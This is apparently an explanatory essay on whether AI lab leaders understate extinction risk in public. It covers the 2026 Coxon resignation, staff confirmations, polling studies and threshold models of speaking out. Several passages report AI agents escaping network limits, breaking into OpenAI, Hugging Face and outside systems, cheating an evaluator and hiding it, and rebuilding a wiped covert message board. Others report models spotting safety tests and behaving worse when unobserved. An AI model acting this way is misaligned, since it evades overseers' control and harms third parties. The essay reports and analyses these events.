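Alexander replied by quoting alarming things that Amodei and others had said in public. Bensinger thought a few striking quotations didn't settle whether Anthropic's average statement, weighted by how visible the company tries to make it, was enough to inform someone who knew nothing about the danger. He complained that Anthropic's home page had no urgent banner warning the public and asking people to write to Congress.

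Bensinger's standard can be written as a weighted average. If statement *i* conveys a level of alarm *a*ᵢ and the company gives it visibility *w*ᵢ, the overall message is

(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose a frank essay scores 8 out of 10 for alarm and product announcements score 1, but the company promotes the announcements nine times as heavily. The average score, weighted by promotion, is then (8 + 9) / 10 = 1.7. Tripling the essay's promotion would raise the average to 2.75. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the dispute measured the real ones.

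The result depends heavily on which statements count. Without product announcements, the company in this example scores 8. Nobody expects a page about a coding tool to discuss extinction, so leaving the subject out may not mislead anyone. But American law requires drug advertisements to mention serious side effects, because people may read nothing else about the drug. Bensinger thinks a company whose product might endanger everyone should meet a far higher standard than an ordinary business. An average also doesn't reflect that people may remember one alarming essay longer than fifty cheerful announcements.

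### The figures on record

Alexander thought the people Bensinger had accused were open about their beliefs. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, had put his probability of doom at 50 percent in a blog post. Alexander also quoted him calling the situation terrifying and favouring a pause, as he had in the 2023 dispute.

Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that "things go really, really badly" and had said he wished there were five to ten more years before human-level AI arrived. He thought a slowdown agreement with China would be very hard to enforce. But he also thought that if the United States stopped selling China advanced chips, slowing down would become a question between him and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

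Alexander thought Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had said they were extremely worried, that catastrophe was plausible, and that slowing down would be good if possible. He thought they did not believe that every strategy except a pause was hopeless, and so had not said it. He conceded that Open Philanthropy worded its statements carefully, but thought it had good reason to. Readers often told him that MIRI had put them off the subject and that his own writing had made them take it seriously.

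These quotations refute the claim that Amodei and Karnofsky hide their worry altogether, but they are weaker evidence about what the public hears. Bensinger pointed out that Amodei gave his number only because an interviewer asked for it, and wrote of the phrase "really, really badly" that "Nobody outside the x-risk ecosystem has any idea what that means". A listener might take it to mean a deep recession or the death of everyone on Earth.

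Karnofsky's figure is blunter, but far fewer people read his blog than hear about Anthropic from its chief executive. A company can employ frank people and still leave most of its audience with a mild impression of the danger. But if the public deserves to know what those people think, Karnofsky met that obligation by publishing his figure.

### Whether Amodei believes what he writes

Shlegeris thought that Amodei and Open Philanthropy's staff had both been reasonably honest about the risk of catastrophic misalignment. He attributed Amodei's calm tone to a sincere belief that the chance of AI takeover is below 5 percent. He believed that most people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy put the chance higher. Shlegeris called Amodei's view indefensible on its merits, and thought Amodei was wrong to doubt that intelligence far above the human level would be much more powerful.

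If Shlegeris is right, asking Amodei to be more candid would achieve little. Someone who wanted him to sound more worried would have to change his mind about how AI systems are likely to behave.

The 5 percent figure is Shlegeris's impression, not something Amodei has announced. It is compatible with Amodei's 25 percent, because AI could go very badly without taking over. If both figures are right, at least 20 of the 25 percentage points must come from other disasters. Alexander largely accepted Shlegeris's account, but added that Amodei seemed to see a high risk of something like a permanent dictatorship. So a reader who takes "25 percent" to mean extinction by rogue AI will overestimate how likely Amodei thinks that is, perhaps several times over.

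Comments by Carlsmith and Zvi Mowshowitz support Shlegeris. Carlsmith remarked that Anthropic's leaders were less worried than he was, and Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay was entirely consistent with his earlier statements and work. Consistency doesn't prove sincerity, since a careful executive can be consistent for years, but one would expect it from someone who believes what he says.

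Shlegeris also said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff had never pressed him to play down his concerns, and that Bensinger hardly knew them. Another commenter replied that Bensinger had mainly meant Anthropic's leaders and the current head of the grant-maker, and that the description fitted them reasonably well. The two sides were therefore largely talking about different people. The commenter estimated that about 55 percent of the safety talent in effective altruism, the movement that shaped Open Philanthropy, worked at Anthropic. If so, many people have a professional reason to defer to the company, though they don't necessarily share its leaders' views.

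The same commenter remembered Ajeya Cotra, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, saying things a few years earlier that resembled Bensinger's list. A sceptic asked ChatGPT to search her writing for examples, and it found mostly caveats, a request not to share a draft report widely, and a worry that a polished report might attract more interest in building powerful AI. The two disagreed about whether any of this counted. The worry was about speeding up AI, not about looking alarmist, and an honest forecaster would include caveats anyway. Published text alone rarely shows whether a writer hedged because of uncertainty or because of how readers might react.

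Bensinger himself had misjudged someone this way. After reading the philosopher Will MacAskill's short review of MIRI's book, he had concluded that MacAskill thought alignment was going well and the leading labs were sensible. In an exchange that Bensinger later published, Shlegeris pointed to the line in which MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". In Shlegeris's view, MacAskill put the risk at about 5 percent and considered the labs reckless. The episode gives reason to doubt Bensinger's descriptions of other people's beliefs. It also somewhat supports his complaint about soft wording, because if a professional reader of such texts can miss the author's alarm, a busy legislator probably will too.

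### Whether Anthropic's safety staff think it has the problem covered

Bensinger approvingly quoted Ryan Greenblatt's narrower criticism of Amodei's January essay. Greenblatt thought Amodei had strongly implied that Anthropic could build powerful AI without imposing an unreasonable risk, as long as it was ahead and had a little time to spare. Greenblatt disagreed, and expected that many Anthropic employees working on alignment, safety and security "don't believe Anthropic has the situation covered".

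The essay gives some support to Greenblatt's reading. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could realistically train its model Claude in 2026 to almost never violate the spirit of its constitution. He was optimistic that better training, tools for inspecting models, public disclosure and new laws could together deal with the risk of AI acting against people. He was most worried about weak laws and the least responsible companies, which implies he was less worried about Anthropic.

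But Amodei also gave reasons to doubt that anyone has the problem under control. He reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered another model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being tested, it behaved worse. He inferred that a dangerous model might deliberately behave well until its release. Someone who only skimmed his conclusions would miss these reasons to worry and feel reassured.

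Greenblatt's claim about the staff is an outsider's prediction, and he named no employees and cited no survey. Evan Hubinger's later estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction fits the prediction, though Hubinger may think most of this danger comes from other companies. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's safety staff could settle the matter by asking whether they think the company could build superintelligence safely with a lead of a few months.

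### Three readings of one sentence

Bensinger's charge is that Amodei holds back. Alexander's defence is that he chooses his words carefully, and Shlegeris's is that he means what he says. Each account leads to different expectations:

| | Holding back | Careful framing | Sincere disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he tells close colleagues | The danger is greater than he says in public | The danger is the same, in blunter words | The danger is the same, for the same reasons |
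| What makes him more outspoken | A lower political cost | A different audience | New evidence |
| What he would do with a free hand | Something stronger than he proposes | What he proposes | What he proposes |

A passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* shows how hard they are to tell apart. After explaining how AI systems might come to act against people, Amodei wrote that he did not think misalignment, and therefore existential risk, was "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". He then called it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening".

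Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent could write this, and so could someone who puts it at 40 percent, because "probable" usually means more likely than not. The words "from first principles" allow an even wider range of beliefs, since they rule out only a theoretical proof and leave open what experiments might show.

The surrounding argument suggests that Amodei's disagreement was sincere, because he gave technical reasons for it. He thought the usual argument for AI takeover wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue a single goal with complete focus, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He also described how those motives could lead an AI to decide to exterminate humanity, for example because people eat animals, or because it believes it is in a video game and has to beat the other players. He would be unlikely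 to include these examples if he were trying to hide a fear of extinction.

Amodei's wording also shows signs of careful framing. "A measurable probability" sounds scientific, but nobody has measured it, and Amodei gave no estimate of his own there. Greenblatt worried that people skimming the essay would not realise how much Amodei thought was at stake, and wrote that a substantial chance of most humans dying "should be jarring".

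The evidence of holding back is stronger on policy than on the size of the risk. In the essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". In the interview Alexander quoted, Amodei had wished for five to ten more years. Both statements can be sincere, because people often wish for things they consider impossible. But someone who read only the essay would learn much more about what he thought was feasible than about what he wanted. Many of the statements in the 2023 dispute had the same problem.

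Amodei openly took political opposition into account. He recommended limited rules while the evidence developed, partly because he expected overreach to cause a backlash. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei would support very strong government action if there were enough political will, and wished he would say so. Amodei came fairly close to saying this when he wrote that there was "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be necessary, though he made this depend on better evidence, not on more support in Congress.

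One change in Amodei's requests fits Greenblatt's guess. In January 2026, when AI risk was unpopular in Washington, he wanted to start with transparency laws for companies. This was less than he had asked of Congress in 2023 or than Anthropic asked for that June. In a footnote to the essay, Amodei said that the company had argued for the same cautious approach whether or not the subject was popular. The retreat could also have a nonpolitical explanation, since he wrote that Anthropic had learned from its own scaling policy how easily rules written in advance turn out to be too rigid.

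In his conclusion, Amodei wrote that the people closest to the technology should "simply tell the truth", that he had always tried to do this, and that he was now doing it "more explicitly and with greater urgency". By his own account, then, he had been less explicit before. This suggests that his earlier public statements left something unsaid, though he may only have changed his emphasis.

### Whether talk of extinction puts people off

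The case for avoiding alarmism depends on how audiences react, and researchers have begun to test this. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

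The catastrophic headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause an existential disaster. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A ten-point version of the question in the third experiment gave a less certain result. People in every group remained more worried about immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses.

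Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, and found no consistent evidence of such distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

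These experiments remove one reason for reticence and weaken another, since people who read about catastrophe became more inclined to agree with the warning. But the shift was small, and participants answered questions soon after reading a few headlines. The experiments also don't show whether people would trust the same warning from a company that sells AI, or think less of an expert who gave it.

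Advocates who want people to act have found extinction a poor theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

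Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. Extinction also came last for willingness to act in the Social Change Lab trial of British adults, so the low ranking itself is fairly well supported.

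However, a message can rank low without backfiring. In the simplest scoring method, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses one each time someone picks it as least compelling. Each question adds one point and subtracts one, so the scores always sum to zero. Even if all 18 messages made people more willing to act, some would still have negative scores. A campaigner can use the survey to choose between messages, but not to find out whether mentioning extinction does harm.

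The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness, because people in focus groups rarely connected the threat to politics. They cared a great deal about jobs, but many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Longer explanations may work better than slogans. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard event about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them.

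The newcomers' response is evidence against the fear that frank talk repels people, but they had chosen to attend an evening event about the end of the world. The study had no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote both the study and the book. The experts' response also matters, because lab staff often worry about their standing with people who already know the field. The study doesn't show whether those experts thought less of the speakers.

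The order in which a speaker raises the dangers may also matter. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions on dials as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence won support for safety measures in all the groups. It began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but if the finding holds up, a speaker can start with what listeners already care about and still warn them of catastrophe. OliviaJ was tempted to say less than that in policy meetings.

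Framing AI risk as a matter of national security is a common way to avoid sounding alarmist, but it may not be the framing voters like most. In the AI Policy Institute poll, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how pollsters described it, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. When pollsters asked directly about losing control of AI, 84 percent agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk. The two questions had different formats, so the 25-point gap does not fairly measure which framing works better. Still, the second result gives little support to the idea that mentioning loss of control puts voters off.

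A lab that fears its warnings sound like hype could test this cheaply by showing two random groups the same paragraph about extinction, attributed to its chief executive for one group and to a university professor for the other. It could then ask both groups whether they believed the paragraph and what they wanted the government to do.

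## The September 2026 resignation and the colleagues who confirmed its warning

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private. He said he had heard these private remarks himself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his post alongside replies from two people who still worked at Anthropic and agreed with him about the danger.

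### The break-ins and the July letter

Coxon's readers had spent the summer hearing about AI models that hacked real companies. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations panel's account, in which the agents passed messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. No person directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some of the traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

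Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. In the case that particularly worried the company, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it (Gonzales 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Anthropic first said that its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later admitted being too sure of this, because the models had also discounted signs that the systems were real. The models were still trying to solve the exercises they had been given, so the cases are better evidence of recklessness than of a wish to seize control.

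On 28 July, days after the news about Hugging Face, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), 1,324 when Willison wrote about it in early August, and roughly 1,400 by September.

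On the evening the letter launched, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn and found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. The staff numbers include many people who don't work on AI models, and a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter.

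The signatories warned that AI might outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but they did not say what might happen next. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the wording was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, and he approved. People could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk, and he believed a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatories.

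Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling". The signatories begin by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares wrote that if some engineers gave a bridge a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapse and others gave it 90 percent, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He was harshest about the later phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing needing only a little extra care. He also suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes hack other companies, while signatories meant machines that might replace humanity.

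For signatories who fear extinction, this was strategic reticence, since they said less than they believed so that more people would join them. Others may have said all they meant. One OpenAI employee, viemccoy, signed while opposing any halt. Nobody tried a blunter version, so Mowshowitz's guess about lost signatures is hard to check. The heads of three labs signed a 2023 statement that used the word "extinction", but it made no specific demand, which probably made it easier to sign.

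### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. He said staff at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake.

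He was milder in interviews. According to Gonzales, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he didn't think it was currently cutting corners on safety. He also said today's AI did not threaten civilisation. He feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to skip steps.

These statements are consistent, because the most careful company in a race can still be acting irresponsibly by racing. But blunt speakers can leave things out too, and someone who read only that "neither company is acting responsibly" would have formed a harsher opinion of Anthropic than Coxon seems to hold.

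His claim about couched phrasing is the closest thing in this dispute to eyewitness testimony of strategic reticence. He had worked at two labs and could compare what people told colleagues with what they told reporters. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, he named nobody, and he gave no example of a private remark alongside a public one. "To sound sensible" is also his interpretation of other people's motives. Some may have chosen their words for legal reasons, or voiced fears at lunch that they discount when they think carefully.

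Axios provides some independent support. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned", though the reporters didn't name any of these people.

Other executives had spoken publicly. Dario Amodei had put a 25 percent chance on things going "really, really badly", and on the day of the July letter Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Sam Altman's public messages varied. In July he said he had discussed the need to slow AI development, Axios reported. About a week before Coxon resigned, Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of explaining AI's benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). He may well believe both, but a viewer who saw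 only the Bloomberg interview would not have come away worried.

### A hearing in New York

Four weeks after the resignation, the New York City Council heard from current and former lab staff. Coxon appeared voluntarily and said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified remotely under subpoena. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, and that Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped.

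Turner also said he had tried from inside Google to stop its contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while its senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposals.

Julie Menin, the New York City Council's speaker, asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to quantify the worst-case risk, but none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) also quotes Logan Graham of Anthropic as saying that "getting this wrong has real consequences, for individuals, institutions, public trust".

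Dwyer withheld a number but said bluntly that companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under control. Graham's sentence is closer to what Coxon complained about, because a reader could not tell from it that the head of alignment science at Graham's company had recently put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent. But a reporter chose that sentence from a longer testimony, and Graham may think the risk is much lower than his colleague does.

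The council could have learned more by calling the researchers themselves. A subpoena might help an employee who has been holding back to protect her influence, because she could tell her managers that she had to appear.

### What the colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon within a day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

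Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building AI. He added that researchers could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour and had no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

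These replies make it very hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled former employee. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is probably the most valuable part, because he would be among the first to know if Anthropic had one. His 10 percent figure, by contrast, is an estimate. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that it is one person's view of an unprecedented event, and that plenty of serious researchers put the figure far lower.

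Neither reply quite confirms that senior people soften their words. Hubinger agreed about what staff believe, and he had been open about his own fears since at least 2023. Marks's remark about seniority fits Coxon's claim, because the people who speak for a company are mostly senior, but Marks didn't say that they mislead anyone.

The replies also do not show how many employees agree. Three people spoke up at a company of more than 5,000, and colleagues who disagreed had little reason to join in. Marks's statement about seniority is an impression, although he is well placed to judge. If he is right, senior staff may be more worried because they see more evidence, or because they joined when the company was small and recruited mainly people who already feared AI.

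In November, Axios returned to the subject in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

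The November report is more specific than Coxon's warning because it concerns particular models, but outsiders can't examine those models, so it is no easier to check. "Many" could mean a few dozen people or half the research staff. Much of the silence around these models may be ordinary confidentiality.

### Ten researchers and their thresholds

Most people in a group can share a fear while almost none of them say so. The economist Timur Kuran, who developed the idea of preference falsification, used it to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including people who took part in them. Citizens who disliked their governments had pretended otherwise, so each of them thought opposition was rarer than it was. When a few people protested without being punished, others began to reveal opinions they had held for years.

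In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of how this can happen suddenly. In the model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will too.

Suppose ten researchers at a lab all privately think the race to superintelligence should stop. The first will say so even if nobody else does. The second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first speaks, the others follow one by one until all ten have spoken.

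Now suppose the second researcher is slightly more cautious and waits for two others to speak instead of one. The first speaks and nobody follows. An outsider sees one alarmed employee and nine who apparently disagree, although none of the ten has changed their opinion of AI.

If *F*(*n*) is the number of researchers whose threshold is *n* or lower, then once *n* people have spoken, the total willing to speak is *F*(*n*). The process stops when *F*(*n*) = *n*. In the first group, *F*(1) is 2, so a second person speaks. In the more cautious group, *F*(1) is 1, so no one follows the first speaker.

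| Thresholds of the ten researchers | How many of them speak |
|---|---:|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, **6**, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |
| 0, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, after a former colleague has already spoken | 10 |

The last row shows how a resignation could matter. The former colleague and the first researcher have both made statements, which is enough for the two people who were waiting for two others to speak, and the rest follow. Someone who leaves a lab may therefore change what people there say without persuading anyone.

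The model simplifies how colleagues influence each other. A post from Hubinger probably counts for more than one from a new engineer, and a person's threshold may rise if the first speaker gets into trouble. The model also predicts the same silence from people with high thresholds, whatever their reasons. One person may be falsifying her preferences because she fears her colleagues' disapproval. Another may be strategically reticent because she expects a lone statement to reduce her influence and achieve nothing, but thinks a joint one might work.

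Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, has applied Kuran's idea to AI. In *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), he reviewed Kuran's book alongside a study of military coups, in which soldiers tend to join whichever side they expect others to join. He has argued that a company's fears for its reputation work similarly, so a few people who speak honestly could change what everyone else considers safe to say. This is more plausible for opinions within one lab, where colleagues see each other's statements, than for a government that has its own reasons to want AI.

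Cascades can also exaggerate agreement. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a claim can seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, applied this to Coxon's post and noted that it can happen with both true and false claims. The number of people voicing concern may understate how many are worried before a cascade, but afterwards it may include some who joined in because everyone else had.

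### Hidden fear, new fear or safer speech

The threshold explanation assumes that lab staff had long been worried and were waiting for others to speak out. They may instead have become worried over the summer, because the incidents gave them new evidence. Or they may have been worried and willing to talk, and faced less risk once their own bosses were saying similar things.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gives the threshold explanation some support. He wrote that he signed the July letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Hubinger and OpenAI's Leo Gao don't fit the explanation well, since both had spoken bluntly when few colleagues did, which puts their thresholds close to zero in Granovetter's terms. It would be more useful to know how long Marks had held his views, or how long Julie Steele, a member of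 OpenAI's safety team, had held hers before she said in September that the industry needed to slow down.

Several people said events had changed their minds. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, wrote when he signed the letter that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. viemccoy thought recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had realised. Mowshowitz, an outsider, said he would have called a forced slowdown premature until the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Christiano, who three years earlier had publicly put the overall chance of doom at 50 percent, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk of losing control in the very near term.

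Speaking out had also become safer. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed the July letter, and Pachocki publicly urged caution again just before Coxon resigned. An OpenAI employee who called for a slowdown that week was agreeing with one of the company's most senior people.

The public record suggests a mix of staff who had become newly afraid and staff who now felt safer speaking, more than a large majority who had been hiding their fear. But people who had kept quiet for years have some reason to say that the summer's events changed their minds, since this is less embarrassing than admitting they were afraid to speak. An anonymous survey of staff's risk estimates in both spring and autumn would have shown whether the fear was new.

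### How the public received it

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to the audience. By September many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity prices, and 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll did not think building data centres rapidly was good. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put more weight on the Hugging Face attack, which gave people a concrete example of AI going rogue.

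The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning at a defence conference that week. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and that he thought the free market and cooperation with government could deal with the potential harms. He was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, because the Pentagon was fighting the company in court over limits on military use of its models and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work elsewhere.

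Other critics wanted evidence. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. This is fair. Coxon was reporting what people believed. An insider can do that without leaking a document, but it gives a regulator very little to act on. Forlini thought the lack of detail might at least make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would not feel they had to prove a case.

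Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, was less surprised by the resignation than by the colleagues who confirmed its warning. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that employees of an American company were saying they might accidentally destroy humanity and had no interest in stopping. He did not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent by themselves. He thought the real danger came from a narrow class of agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days unsupervised, and that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue.

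Newport therefore rejected the warning about extinction but took the confirmations as proof of recklessness, and suggested that Congress should act. His response is a partial success for lab staff who hope that candour will lead to regulation, but a disaster for those who hope it will earn the public's trust.

### The suspicion of marketing

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic hoped to sell shares weeks later at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and the fear marketing theory is that investors will pay more for a company whose product is powerful enough to end the world. Critics also repeated the older charge of regulatory capture.

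Coxon had an unusually good answer. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he kept none of them. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives was unlikely to raise its value.

This clears Coxon of trying to profit from Anthropic's offering, but not the colleagues who stayed. Their best defence is what they wrote. A company that wanted to impress investors might boast that its technology was dangerously powerful, but it would hardly add that it had no plan for controlling it. Hubinger's post would also have been very risky as marketing. David Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded by demanding that Anthropic's offering wait until someone had investigated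 the claims.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes the AI investor Azeem Azhar as saying that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the risk had "better appear on their S-1", the document in which an American company describes itself to investors before a public offering. Leaving the risk out would be hard to reconcile with Hubinger's estimate, but including it would prove little, because lawyers list even unlikely risks in these documents.

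### Whether earlier caution made the warning shocking or less believable

Axios described millions of people suddenly discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton had already put them at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and Amodei had said 25 percent a year earlier. These estimates were public, but most people had never come across them. If labs had repeated them in their ordinary announcements, Hubinger's post would have told people nothing new.

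Reticence can't explain all of the surprise, though, because Hinton, Leike and Sharma had each warned the public plainly and reached far fewer people. Perhaps the labs could have prepared the public better, but people who hadn't yet heard of an AI hacking a real company might have ignored them too.

There is less sign that earlier caution made the warning harder to believe. Soares had predicted that advisers who softened their message would lose trust when they later spoke frankly. In September, however, the critics mostly asked why people who feared extinction kept building the technology, or why they offered no proof. "It is their company. They could just stop," the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had written about the July letter. More candour in earlier years would not have answered him, and might have made the question more pressing. It might have slightly weakened the suspicion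 that the warning was marketing, because a warning seems less like a sales pitch if the company was already giving it when it had no shares to sell.

### Those who stayed, and what followed

Rosenbacke and colleagues recorded in October that Hubinger was still at Anthropic. Benton left for METR. Anthropic said publicly that it had always been open about AI's risks. Hubinger's case fits Neel Nanda's prediction that a lab would be unlikely to fire a researcher for candour, but Nanda had worried more about researchers losing influence, which outsiders can't observe. Anthropic would also have found it awkward to punish Hubinger for a warning that its chief executive soon took up himself.

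Within a week of the resignation, Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, and promised outside evaluators permanent access like employees have. Altman agreed and made the same promise. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, and Hassabis supported the direction but said the details needed work. The timing suggests that Coxon's post added pressure, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with the break-ins.

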